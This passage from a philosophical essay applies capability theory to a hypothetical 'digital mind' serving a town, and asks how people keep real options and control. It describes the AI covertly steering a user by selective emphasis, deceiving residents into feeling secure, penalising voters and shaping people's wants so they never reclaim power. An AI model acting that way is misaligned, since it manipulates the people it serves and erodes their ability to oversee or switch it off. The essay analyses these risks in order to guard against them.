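| Persuasion | A neighbour argues that the council wastes money | Yes, she can answer back or ask someone else |
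| Advertising | A poster for a new film shows people happily at home on polling day | Mostly, because she knows that someone is selling something |
| Covert steering | An assistant mentions the council's failures and leaves out its successes | Hardly, because she doesn't know there is anything to resist |
| Direct alteration of the brain | An implant removes her interest in politics | No, because it bypasses her judgement |

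One proposal is to allow only influence that works by giving reasons. This rule handles implants and most persuasion well. But it would also forbid parents from teaching small children to share before the children can follow an argument for it. It would forbid a drug that lifts severe depression, because the drug changes a patient's wants without giving her reasons, even though she may be much better able to think about her life afterwards. And it seems to allow the digital mind's influence on Elena, since everything it told her was true and relevant.

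Openness is another possible test. It rules out covert steering, but telling people about an influence doesn't always weaken it. A gambler may know why a slot machine flashes and still be unable to leave.

A third proposal relies on consent. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. It warns that a system could otherwise push users towards a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence. On this view, a man who asks an assistant to help him lose his taste for gambling has no complaint when it does. Consent works well if he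 gives it before the influence starts, but it is worth much less from someone like Elena after two years of daily conversation, because the system may have produced the consent as well as the wants.

A capability theorist can use practical reason as the test. Influence is acceptable if it leaves the person at least as able as before to examine it, get a second opinion and undo its effects. Education passes if it equips children to criticise their teachers, and fails if it trains them never to do so. The depression drug can pass if the patient agrees beforehand with independent advice and can stop taking it. The implant fails because it removes the interest that might have led Elena to question it. The theorist does not have to say which wants are good, so the test suits Nussbaum's political liberalism.

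An honest argument can also fail this test. Suppose the digital mind argues far better than anyone Elena could consult and is available all day. People ought to be convinced by good arguments, however skilled the arguer, but neither Elena nor her friends can tell whether these arguments are sound or merely too clever for her. The remedy is to give her an adviser of similar skill who is independent of the digital mind. The digital mind may then argue as well as it can.

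How deep the influence goes also matters. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants to practical goals, then commitments tied to a person's identity, and finally abstract values. A poster may give Elena a short-term want to see a film, which she can judge by her other commitments. Two years of daily conversation with a companion can influence the commitments and values she would use to judge. This gives more reason to restrict the companion than the poster, even if each of the companion's remarks is milder than the poster.

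### London and Heidari's conditions

The ethicist Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari have tried to define exactly when an AI system benefits someone. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from Sen's way of writing down what a person can do. Let x stand for her resources, c for her own characteristics and s for the conditions of her society. If f is one way of using her resources, then it gives her the functionings

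b = f(x; s, c).

London and Heidari call a person's capability set her freedom, Q. Her real freedom, Q\*, consists of the lives in Q that keep her at or above the threshold for every basic capability. They suggest Nussbaum's ten capabilities as the basic ones. The model also includes her considered values, v, which rate each life separately on each of her goals. One life beats another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Her maximal lives, M, are those in Q that no other life in Q beats.

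Suppose Ruth, who has retired, cares about writing and about her family. She could lead three lives, rated out of 10 on each:

- mostly writing: (8, 3);
- mostly family: (4, 7);
- mostly television: (2, 3).

The first two are maximal because neither beats the other and both beat television. London and Heidari don't add the scores together because they don't want to assume that a gain in writing can always make up for a loss to the family.

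They set two conditions that an AI system must meet for its treatment of Ruth to be permissible:

1. Q\* must not become empty. She must keep at least one life in which she is above every threshold.
2. For every life in M, she must afterwards have a life at least as good on every goal.

An assistant that takes away the television life meets the second condition, but one that takes away the writing life fails it, because none of her remaining options has an 8 for writing. If the assistant handled her paperwork so well that she could have (8, 7), it would be helping her.

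London and Heidari distinguish such help from weaker benefits. A smart speaker that lets Ruth play music without finding her phone gives her a new option, but probably not one that matters to her plans. A benefit is meaningful if it improves a person's access to basic capabilities, as a system that finds people in collapsed buildings does, or advances their life plans. A planner for shopping and cooking might advance the life plans of a man in the early stages of cognitive decline who loves to entertain.

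The first condition is weak on its own. A system could reduce the lives in Ruth's Q\* from a hundred to one and still meet it. London and Heidari accept this because they intend the condition only as a minimum and rely on the second condition to protect what Ruth cares about.

The second condition, however, depends on Ruth's values, which London and Heidari treat as fixed, leaving changes in them to later work. Suppose the assistant first convinces Ruth that writing is worthless. She now values only family, so M contains only the family life, and the assistant can take away the writing life without violating the condition, which it could not have done before. London and Heidari distinguish considered values from passing preferences, so a sudden craving would not have this effect, but a lasting change of values would.

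The first condition offers a better repair, because practical reason is one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. If an assistant leaves Ruth below the threshold for practical reason in every life open to her, Q\* is empty, whatever she now values. We could also judge any loss by both her old values and her new ones, but then the assistant would have to refuse if she really had tired of writing and asked it to sell her desk. An exception for things she gives up on her own initiative would bring back the question of whether the initiative was hers.

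London and Heidari also separate five ways in which one party can wrong another. The examples in the table are adapted from theirs.

| Failure | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts someone for her own good without sufficient grounds | A son has a device monitor his mother, who values privacy more than safety |
| Coercion | Threatens to make someone worse off, with no right to do so | A jobs website locks out anyone who won't hand over private data |
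| Deception | Controls information so that someone chooses what the other party prefers | A manufacturer hides how much its device records |
| Exploitation | Uses someone for another's material gain | A social network keeps people scrolling at the expense of their health |
| Domination | Has the power to make someone choose what it wants, whatever her values | Whoever decides what a platform shows steers its users towards a political movement |

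Paternalism can be justified only under strict conditions. London and Heidari describe a passenger so absorbed in conversation that she boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls her off it. Pulling her off is justified because the friend knows where she wants to go, she doesn't realize she is on the wrong train, there is no time to tell her, and the tug does her little harm. Stopping the whole train would be out of proportion. Similarly, a sober person might install software that stops him from sending messages when he is drunk.

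Telling these failures apart helps in choosing a remedy. For example, requiring the jobs website to publish its data policy would do little for an applicant who has nowhere else to look for work. Elena's case is closest to deception, which in this account includes filtering true information so that an option looks worse than it is.

London and Heidari do not intend their model to be used as an automatic check, and they expect that turning it into one would raise serious ethical and technical problems. More recently, Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, propose a practical way to assess particular AI tools by examining how they affect central capabilities through conversion factors. For example, a medical tool that predicts the course of an illness might be meant to improve health but help only patients whose clinic can act on the prediction. Their approach is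 meant to guide AI developers' everyday decisions, beyond what the law requires.

Ratti and Graves also point out that technology can change people's idea of what a capability is. Social media, for instance, has influenced what people mean by a personal relationship. This gives a digital mind another way to satisfy a list in name only. If Elena came to think of friendship as having something agreeable to talk to, she might report that her capability for affiliation was excellent even though she had no human friends. Anyone who assesses the capability should therefore use a description of it that the digital mind did not supply.

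### What laws and company rules forbid

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks either one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

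The ban protects practical reason, but more narrowly than Nussbaum's list would. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission named physical, psychological, financial and economic harms as the main ones that count. Elena has lost no money and is in good spirits, so a court might well find that she has suffered no significant harm. On a capability standard, damage to her practical reason is a loss in itself. The ban also concerns decisions, and two years of conversation might change her values without leading to any identifiable decision.

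There are good reasons for a law to be narrower than a list. A court needs something that can be proved, and a ban on everything that weakens people's judgement might cover much advertising, religion and politics. The legislators said that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

Leading AI developers' published rules for their models go further than the European ban in some respects. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses. Claude is supposed to treat influence it would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts selective emphasis as steering. OpenAI's rule describes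 what happened to Elena better than the ban does, and it does not depend on proof of harm.

But these rules don't show how the models behave. We need studies of real conversations for that, like the study of Claude described earlier. The companies also write the rules themselves and have revised them several times, so a user who relies on them depends on the company's continued goodwill.

### Pettit on adapting and pleasing

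The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if they never use it. He calls this domination. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit 2001) argues that Sen's idea of capability, properly understood, already requires options that don't depend on anyone's favour.

Pettit begins with Sen's view that people can be free without making every choice themselves. If doctors follow an unconscious patient's known wish to avoid a treatment, they respect her freedom even though she chooses nothing at the time. Her preference must decide the outcome, so doctors who skipped the treatment only to save money would not be respecting her freedom, even though she would get what she prefers.

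He then argues that her preference must be decisive in two respects:

1. It must be decisive whatever she prefers. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by coming to prefer prison.
2. It must be decisive whether or not powerful people like her. Otherwise someone with a harsh master could become free just by learning to flatter him, or by losing her distaste for flattery.

The first point is Berlin's, and Sen accepts it explicitly. Pettit adds the second. He thinks that anyone who accepts one must accept the other, because in both cases someone would gain freedom by adapting to those who have power over her.

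The parallel is not exact, because flattery can expand a person's options. A prisoner who comes to like her cell is still locked in, but a servant who flatters her master into unlocking the door can go out, even if she may later lose that option.

The servant's capability set shows part of what is wrong in her case. She can go out, or she can tell her master what she thinks of him, but she can't do both, because he locks the door if she is frank. A capability theorist can therefore say, without using Pettit's idea of domination, that she lacks an important combination of functionings. The philosopher Jonah Goldwater defends a related view about freedom in general. He argues that the cases Pettit describes as unfreedom without interference do involve interference, so we don't need a separate idea of domination to explain them.

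This works less well for a master who demands nothing. Pettit imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his fortune on his poor subjects. He gives them plenty of food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals, and he doesn't mind if they decline any of it. They can have (1, 1) today, but he is not bound to continue. Pettit concludes that they have good prospects of functioning well but not the capability to do so.

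The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that access to a good thing counts no matter how a person got it. Pettit replies that few people would accept this after thinking about the ruler, especially if his subjects could make their future more secure by fawning on his family.

Most capability theorists accept something close to Pettit's conclusion about slavery. Nussbaum says that virtually all of them would prohibit slavery, even if a majority favoured it and the slave had agreed to it by contract. A slave with a generous owner might currently have more options than a poor free labourer, so the prohibition is hard to explain by current options alone.

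### Sen's reply and the need for care

Sen did not accept that capability requires freedom from domination. Qizilbash, in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, sets out the three cases Sen used in reply, all about a disabled woman who needs help to leave her house:

1. Nobody helps her, so she can't go out.
2. Volunteers always help her out of goodwill, so she can go out whenever she likes.
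3. She has well-paid servants who must obey her, so she can go out whenever she likes.

In Pettit's view, she is free to go out only in the third case. Sen thought this leaves out the large difference between being stuck at home and being able to leave. He accepted that the difference between volunteers and servants also matters, but he saw it as a separate aspect of freedom that the idea of capability does not have to include.

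Qizilbash finds the two views closer than this exchange suggests. Sen's cases involve only one functioning, moving around. If depending on volunteers undermines the woman's self-respect, a list that includes the social bases of self-respect, as Nussbaum's does, can also distinguish the second case from the third.

This repair depends on what we mean by self-respect. If self-respect is a feeling, a digital mind could keep people dependent and make them feel good about it. Nussbaum's wording is safer because it refers to the social bases of self-respect, such as a person's ability to complain about her helpers without losing their help.

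Nussbaum thinks dependence would remain even in a just society, since everyone depends on others as a child and some people do all their lives. She also wants carers to reach the threshold for each capability, because caring for someone can be crushing work. Pettit accepts that people need one another, but he worries that someone who desperately needs a helper will put up with petty interference and do anything to please the helper. Both concerns apply when the helper is a digital mind. An old man is not wronged just by needing an assistant that dresses him, drives him and manages his money, but he is in trouble if he is afraid to criticise it or if nobody would take its place.

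### Secure functionings

Wolff and de-Shalit reach a similar conclusion from the study of poverty. In *Disadvantage*, which Robeyns counts among capability theories, they argue that people need real opportunities for secure functionings. If two women have the same job and wage, but only one could be dismissed tomorrow, she is worse off than the other.

Insecurity in one part of life also spreads to others. A woman who fears losing her job may accept dangerous work to keep it, or she may eat less so that she can save, which leaves her worse nourished even if she is never dismissed.

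Security covers more threats than domination does. A drought or a power cut can take away a person's food without anyone having power over her. Pettit's idea of domination also covers cases in which the risk looks small. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the oil-rich ruler will lose interest. The chance that his gifts last 20 years is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so Wolff and de-Shalit would call his subjects insecure. If the yearly chance were one in a million, they would presumably be less worried, but Pettit would still say that the subjects lack capabilities, however likely the ruler is to keep giving.

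Pettit's view of such a reliable ruler is open to dispute, and the dispute matters for AI because a developer might one day build a digital mind that is almost certain never to withdraw an option. A defender of Pettit can say that the subjects still depend on the ruler's permission and can't demand anything. A critic can answer that a permission nobody will ever withdraw is as good as a right. Whichever side is right, control matters in practice because the subjects can't measure the ruler's reliability, and a digital mind that manages people's information could influence how reliable they think it is.

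Pettit also considers whether a guarantee of good functioning might be enough, without the freedom to decline it. He doubts such a guarantee could be secure, because whoever can stop people from opting out can presumably also stop them from opting in. For example, if a digital mind could make every resident eat well whether they liked it or not, it could also stop them from eating.

### What could hold a far more capable party

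Pettit describes three ways citizens control a government without running it. The government may fear how citizens will react. Activists may represent people who share their interests. And regulations may make governors live under their own laws, so that governors also lose when citizens do.

Residents' reactions to a town's digital mind matter only if the residents can do without it or replace it. The town therefore needs a paper copy of the electoral roll, staff who can still run the buses, and a rival supplier who could take over. These precautions get more expensive as people's skills fade. London and Heidari observe that relying on an AI system for something essential itself creates a high-stakes situation, because the person becomes vulnerable to the system's faults.

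An independent inspector with access to the system's records could represent residents who are too busy or too contented to look. Regulation is harder because a digital mind will never need the clinic it closes, as a mayor might. The town could make the digital mind's owner depend on the clinic for income. This would restrain the owner, but it would protect the clinic only as long as the owner controlled the digital mind.

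One objection is that a written list would not restrain a party far more capable than the people it serves. Such a party could ignore the list, reinterpret it, or persuade the officials who enforce it. Nussbaum notes that even a constitution that is hard to amend does not enforce itself, and that people need access to courts and judges they can trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jaggar's criticism that Nussbaum pays too little attention to unequal power, and the inequality here could be extreme.

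The objection is right that a list has no force of its own. A written rule works mainly by helping many people act together. If the town has agreed that cancelling an election is grounds for switching the digital mind off, the residents don't need to debate what the cancellation means, and each can expect the others to act. The agreement helps only while the residents together are strong enough to switch the mind off.

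The list is therefore most useful before anyone hands over that much power. The town can let the digital mind plan the bus routes without giving it control of the police, courts and electricity supply too. The town can also hand over one service at a time and check that it can take each one back. Competition may pressure the town to give up more control, since a town that keeps people in charge may be slower or poorer than its neighbours.

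If people have already lost the power to take anything back, their options depend on how the digital mind is disposed to act. Developers can try to build a digital mind that keeps caring about human options, which could make those options very likely to last. That would be very valuable, but on Pettit's view its users would be in the same position as the ruler's subjects unless they could still inspect its aims and have them changed.

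Pettit allows that power over others need not dominate them if its holder must be guided by the interests they would readily avow. A digital mind that shaped those interests could meet that standard without giving up any control. It could ask the residents whether they wanted any of their powers back, and they would say no. Protecting practical reason is therefore part of keeping options secure, because people who can no longer question an arrangement are unlikely to use any power they still have to change it.

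## Setting thresholds and checking that people really have the capability

Suppose Elena's town has adopted Nussbaum's list and kept enough control over the digital mind to enforce it. An inspector checking whether residents have what the town owes them must still find out how much of each capability is enough and what each resident is really able to do.

### From an abstract item to a standard

Nussbaum leaves the exact threshold to each nation's legislators and courts, but wants it to be "aspirational but not utopian". If a town promised each of its 100 residents a weekly hour with the mayor, it could not keep that promise, because the mayor would need 100 hours a week. If it promised only that no law would forbid voting, it could keep that promise without helping a resident who cannot reach the polling station.

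To measure whether residents can take part effectively in politics, the town has to divide this capability into parts, such as voting, standing for office and speaking at meetings, and then decide what is enough of each. The table uses invented thresholds to show how it might do this for voting.

| What voting requires | Possible threshold | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| An equal vote | Every adult has one vote, and all votes count the same | Read the law and compare the electoral roll with the population |
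| Getting there | Every resident can reach a polling station within 30 minutes or vote from home | Make the journey, including in a wheelchair |
| Knowing the options | Every resident can find out what each candidate proposes, in a language they understand | Ask a sample of residents to find out and explain it |
| Safety | Nobody loses a job or a service because of how they vote | Investigate complaints and examine employers' and service records |

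Nussbaum thinks some capabilities must be equal for everyone, while others may only need to be adequate. She argues that giving women half as many votes as men would insult them, even if half a vote were useful. She also thinks religious freedom must be equal, so it would be unjust if Christians had their holy day free but Jews and Seventh-day Adventists lost their jobs for refusing to work on Saturdays. For housing, she thinks a decent and ample standard may be enough, even if some people have bigger houses.

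Some residents with severe cognitive disabilities will never be able to compare candidates, however clearly the town explains the choice. Nussbaum keeps the same goal for them and suggests that a guardian could vote on their behalf.

It would be better for the town to base the travel limit on how far people with jobs, small children or bad knees can travel before they have to give up than on what journey residents would accept. People who are used to walking for two hours may accept two hours, and a digital mind could persuade them to accept three. No journey time is exactly right, so the inspector should also report how many residents would fall short if the limit were 20 or 40 minutes. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) recommends this kind of check for any threshold.

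Nussbaum does not settle whether poor countries should have the same thresholds as rich ones. Lower thresholds seem disrespectful to people who happen to be born in poor countries. Using the same thresholds everywhere would require rich countries to pay part of the cost, and might leave each nation too little room to decide for itself.

### Shortfalls that plenty elsewhere cannot cancel

Nussbaum holds that a nation cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by giving people money or a lot of another capability. If a government violates a woman's religious freedom, she has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sports star who can't read. If his society has agreed that literacy matters, justice requires teaching him to read if at all possible, rather than paying him more. For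 the same reason, the digital mind could not compensate Elena for losing her vote by giving her excellent medical care.

The obvious objection is that no town can afford everything. In *Objective standards*, his 2009 seminar notes at Pomona College, Michael Green asks whether a society that treats all the capabilities as equally important must pay for every attempt to save a life, even if that leaves less money for making lives better. The threshold partly resolves this, because the list entitles people to a life of normal length, not to every extra day that medicine could provide. But it doesn't resolve the case of a town that can save a young patient only by spending the money for its school.

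Nussbaum calls such choices tragic. She accepts that governments may have to set priorities temporarily, but she thinks they still wrong the people who go without. Similarly, someone who has €100 and owes €100 to each of two people must choose whom to pay first, but paying one doesn't cancel the debt to the other. Sen thinks we cannot rank the options in tragic cases. Nussbaum replies that sometimes we can, because one option may be clearly better even though every option wrongs somebody.

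Because the debt remains, the government has to look for a way to end the conflict. Many poor parents in India kept their children out of school because they needed the children's wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to a family than the lost wages. According to Nussbaum, these measures almost eliminated illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. So when the town says it cannot afford both a clinic and a school, the inspector should ask how and when it expects to afford both.

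To help decide what to do first, Wolff and de-Shalit look for "fertile" functionings, which lead to others, and "corrosive" disadvantages, which cause further ones. For Vasanti, a loan was fertile because it helped her to earn a living, stay away from her abusive husband and take part in politics. A council with little money might therefore set up a loan scheme before it builds a park, but residents would still be entitled to the park.

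People can also agree on some priorities without agreeing on exact weights. In an example of Sen's, four people value a unit of literacy at ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕ of a unit of health. All four would choose one unit of literacy and two of health over two of literacy and one of health.

### What people could do and what records show

Records mostly show what people did, not what they could have done. Nussbaum infers from the high turnout in Gujarat that its people are able to vote, and admits that it is hard to find this out in any other way. The inference works in only one direction. A resident who voted was able to vote, but one who didn't may or may not have been. (Nor does voting show that she was free to stay at home.)

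Researchers have mostly used functionings as a substitute for capabilities. In *Do capability and functioning differ?*, Al-Janabi (2017) tested how much difference this makes, using the British questionnaire ICECAP-A. It has one question on each of five areas: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. As *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A* explains, each question has four possible answers, worded in terms of what "I am able to" do or "can have". Al-Janabi changed the form so that people reported both what they were able to do and what they did.

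The 943 respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis. Their answers about capability and functioning matched in 86% of cases, and capability was higher in 12%. In the other 2%, people reported doing more than they were able to, which is impossible. Among those who answered every question, 34% reported more capability than functioning in at least one area. This suggests that functionings are a fairly good guide to averages, but that an inspector who relied on them would misjudge at least one area of life for roughly one person in three. Each respondent gave both answers, however, so someone who wrongly believed she could not do something would have reported no gap.

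Most people seem to understand questions about capability. For *Can capabilities be self-reported?* (2013), Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues listened to 34 people think aloud as they filled in the ICECAP-A questionnaire, and found errors or difficulties in 16 of 170 answers. One man wondered whether a question about the love he "can have" meant the love he was worthy of. For *Test–Retest Reliability of Capability Measurement in the UK General Population* (2014), Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues gave people the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. Their answers were moderately consistent, but this doesn't show that the answers were true, because people can consistently hold a false belief.

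ICECAP-A measures stability by asking people whether they are able to feel settled and secure. Nussbaum says that a government has not provided security if it "bewitches people into believing they are secure when they are not". A digital mind that deceived people in this way would probably raise the town's stability scores.

Changes in wording can matter too. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* used the Chinese version of ICECAP-A, which replaces "love/friendship" with "kindness" to suit the local culture. Someone with kind nurses and no friends might answer the two versions differently.

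The Oxford questionnaire OxCAP-MH, developed for mental health research, covers 16 topics, including influence over local decisions. *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement* describes how the questionnaire converts answers worth 1 to 5 points each into a score from 0 to 100. Someone who gives the best answer to 15 questions and the worst answer on local decisions gets 15 × 5 + 1 = 76 points out of 80. Since the minimum is 16, her score is 100 × (76 − 16)/64, or about 94. An inspector who saw only the total would think she was doing very well, although she might have no political influence.

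Weighting the questions by what people care about could make this worse. In *Does the relative importance of the OxCAP-MH's capability items differ*, respondents in Austria gave great weight to self-determination and much less to community matters such as influencing local decisions. A digital mind that put people off politics could further reduce the weight they give to political influence. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* describes how the designers of ASCOT, a social care measure, try to avoid adaptive preferences by taking their weights from the general public and their topics from care professionals. This helps if only the people receiving care have adapted their preferences, but not if one system has influenced everybody's.

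The table compares the kinds of evidence an inspector might have after a digital mind had shaped residents' wants and beliefs.

| Evidence | Example | Is it still reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and material conditions | The election rules; a timed journey to the polling station | Yes, if the inspector collects it without the digital mind's help |
| Use of an option | Elena voted last year | Yes, it shows that she could vote then |
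| Non-use of an option | Elena didn't vote last year | No, because there are many possible reasons |
| Factual answers | "The bus took 40 minutes" | Fairly, because the inspector can check them |
| Judgements of one's own ability | "I am able to be independent" | No, unless other evidence supports them |

Legal and material conditions are the best place to start checking, but they don't show whether people have the internal capabilities. A polling station next door is little use to a resident who believes the police will arrest her if she goes in.

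### Counting the shortfalls

Once the inspector knows who falls below which thresholds, the results need putting together. Alkire and Foster's method, which researchers use to measure poverty, has three steps:

1. For each person, count the capabilities in which they fall below the threshold.
2. Choose a cut-off k, and count a person as deprived if they are short of at least k capabilities.
3. Multiply H, the share of people who count as deprived, by A, the average share of capabilities that those people lack. The result is the index M₀ = H × A.

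Suppose the inspector checks five equally weighted capabilities for four residents. Ana lacks none, Ben lacks one, Carla lacks two and David lacks four.

| | Short of at least two (k = 2) | Short of at least one (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Carla and David | Ben, Carla and David |
| Share of people, H | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Average shortfall, A | (2 + 4)/(2 × 5) = 60% | (1 + 2 + 4)/(3 × 5) ≈ 47% |
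| Index, M₀ | 0.30 | 0.35 |

If Ben lacks only the vote, he does not count as deprived when k is 2, and his missing vote adds nothing to the index. In effect, his other four capabilities make up for it, which Nussbaum rules out. Only k = 1 fits her claim, because then every shortfall counts. Alkire and Foster say that k = 1 would suit a case in which each shortfall was a terrible abuse of human rights.

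The higher cut-off also rewards the town more for helping Carla than for helping David, even though he lacks more capabilities. If the town gives Carla one of the two capabilities she lacks, she no longer counts as deprived, and the index falls from 0.30 to 0.20. If it gives David one of the four he lacks, the index falls only to 0.25. With k = 1, either change reduces the index from 0.35 to 0.30.

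There are reasons to prefer a higher cut-off. Alkire and Foster point out that when there are many items, k = 1 may classify most of the population as poor, and that a single shortfall may have causes other than poverty. Data errors also matter more when k = 1. Suppose the records wrongly show a shortfall 5% of the time for each of ten items, and the errors are independent. Someone who lacks nothing then has a 40% chance of appearing short of at least one item, but only a 9% chance of appearing short of two or more. k = 2 may be sensible for finding the poorest people quickly, but if the aim is to find out whether the town has met its obligations, the inspector should recheck doubtful cases instead of ignoring single shortfalls.

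The choice of cut-off can affect groups differently. Alkire and Foster applied their method to data on income, health, health insurance and schooling from 45,884 American adults. Raising the cut-off from one shortfall to two reduced the index by about 51% for white adults, 37% for African Americans and 25% for Hispanic adults, though the order of the three groups stayed the same.

Alkire and Foster also suggest that k could be higher if people who have six functionings tend not to value a seventh. That would make the measure depend on preferences again. If a digital mind persuaded comfortable residents that voting was worthless, an inspector who followed Alkire and Foster's suggestion might raise k and stop counting people who lacked only the vote.

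Even with k = 1, the town should not simply try to minimise the index. If it took away Ana's vote and gave Carla the two capabilities she lacks, shortfalls would drop from seven to six and the index from 0.35 to 0.30, but the town would have wronged Ana. The inspector therefore needs to report shortfalls by person and by item, and the town must not offset one against another.

### When nobody uses an option

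Suppose 60 residents voted ten years ago and nobody votes now. The polling station still opens, the law is the same and residents say they are content. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Free choice: residents have thought about it and prefer to spend their time on other things.
- Lost ability: they no longer know how to find out what the candidates propose or how to judge it.
- Hidden cost: they have noticed that people who vote against the mayor wait longer for repairs.
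- Shaped indifference: the digital mind has distracted them whenever they became curious about politics.

One of these can lead to another. If residents freely choose not to vote for 20 years, there may be nobody left who knows how to run an election.

Green's notes mention a related problem raised by a student, Jenn Wilcox. If a society gives people only capabilities, those with adaptive preferences may never use them. Green thinks educating children would prevent most such cases. This seems plausible where custom has lowered people's hopes, but education would do less for Elena, who lost interest in politics as an adult, or for children whose teacher is the digital mind.

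### Four checks and their weaknesses

To investigate why people don't use an option, an inspector could ask them to try it, measure what they would lose by leaving the digital mind, compare them with people it has influenced less, and test their skills. Only the comparison has a close precedent in the capability literature. The other three are original proposals that extend that literature, and they need testing.

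The inspector could arrange trial use by paying a random sample of residents to follow the council for six months and vote in a practice election. If they cannot do this, they may have lost the ability. If their repairs start to take longer, taking part has a hidden disadvantage. If some of them keep following the council after the payments stop, their earlier indifference may have come from habit or from the digital mind.

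The sample has to be large enough to include people with unusual problems. If 10 of the 100 residents face an obstacle, a random sample of 10 has a 33% chance of missing all of them, while a sample of 30 has about a 2% chance. A trial can also mislead because officials may behave well while someone is watching, or because taking part gives residents an interest they didn't have before. Some options, such as divorce, are impossible to try out. A trial with a few people also doesn't show what would happen if everyone came at once to a hall with 20 seats.

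The inspector should check what a resident would lose by giving up the digital mind. Elena might lose her medical reminders and her easiest way of reaching friends, and spend three more hours a week on paperwork. If so, she may avoid anything that could upset the arrangement, including voting to restrict it. A large loss doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since a patient would also lose a lot by leaving an excellent doctor. The inspector should therefore separate the loss of a useful service from penalties, such as the digital mind refusing to pass on her messages. A small loss doesn't prove much either, because someone who could easily leave may have stopped wanting to.

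Researchers already compare groups to look for adaptation. Ubels and Schlander (2023), in *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, used ICECAP-A answers from 6,756 people to test whether healthy people and people with seven health conditions responded to the questions in the same way. The answers were similar enough to compare the groups' averages. But Ubels and Schlander warn that this does not rule out adaptation, because their test cannot easily detect a group that shifts all its answers in the same direction. They also say it is unclear who should be in the reference group, since its members need enough capabilities not to have adapted themselves.

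In the town, the inspector could choose 60 volunteers and randomly assign 30 of them to spend three months without the digital mind. If 12 of those 30 then voted and none of the others did, the digital mind would be a likely cause of the non-voting. Random assignment matters because people who already disliked politics may have chosen to talk to the digital mind more. If the two groups voted at the same rate, the digital mind's influence might have lasted longer than three months. The inspector could also compare the town with one that has no digital mind, but people there may have adapted to something else, as the widows in the 1944 survey had.

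To test skills, the inspector could ask residents to find a candidate's proposals, fill in a ballot paper and give the best case for and against voting. Someone who can do all this probably has the internal capability. However, bored people may do worse than they could, and tests may favour educated people. The tests also don't measure outside obstacles. The results should be anonymous and never decide who may vote, since American states once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting.

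The table shows the results an inspector would typically expect if one cause explained most of the non-use.

| Main cause | Trial use | Cost of exit | People influenced less | Skill test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | Residents manage, and most then stop | Usually low | They seldom vote either | Pass |
| Lost ability | Residents struggle | High if they now depend on help | They cope better | Fail |
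| Hidden cost | Residents manage, but suffer for it | High if the digital mind imposes the penalty | They vote more if they escape the penalty | Pass |
| Shaped indifference | Residents manage, and some continue | Often low | They vote more | Pass |

It is hardest to tell whether people have freely chosen not to do something or have been made indifferent to it. If the digital mind has deeply influenced everyone, the trial may not spark any interest, and there may be no uninfluenced people to compare the residents with. The inspector can still report that residents are able to vote, but should record their capability for practical reason as unverified rather than secure.

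The town then has to decide what to do while it remains uncertain. Closing an unused polling station would save a little money, but if residents later wanted it back, they might be unable to vote for its return. The town should therefore never close it just because nobody uses it. Anyone who wants to close it, including the digital mind, should have to show that residents stay away freely, and even then the town should keep it open for those who may change their minds.

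## Revising the list when human lives change radically

Nussbaum's list keeps options open for people who may change their minds, but she worded it for human lives as they are now. Later people might have no jobs, live for 300 years or run on a computer. The first item on the list is living to the end of a human life "of normal length". Another includes security against violent assault, which only someone with a body can suffer. The last covers seeking employment and having meaningful relationships "with other workers".

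The table shows how four changes would affect each item. "Reword" means the item still protects something important but needs a new specification.

| Item | No need for human labour | Very long lives | Altered bodies and minds | People running as software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life | Stays | Reword "normal length" | Stays | Reword for pauses and copies |
| Bodily health | Stays | Stays | Reword "good health" | Mostly loses its point |
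| Bodily integrity | Stays | Reword reproductive choice | Reword to cover implants | Reword to cover editing |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Stays | Stays | Reword for new senses | Stays |
| Emotions | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Practical reason | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Affiliation | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Other species | Stays | Stays | Stays | Reword to require living things |
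| Play | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Control over one's environment | Reword work and property | Reword property and office | Reword "search" | Reword votes and property |
| Missing from the list | Income, bargaining power | Freedom to stop treatment, room for newcomers | Freedom to refuse alteration | Control over one's own running |

### An economy that needs no human labour

Suppose machines can do every job in the town better and more cheaply than people can. Ruan analyses a class of scenarios with economies close to this one, without predicting when they might arise.

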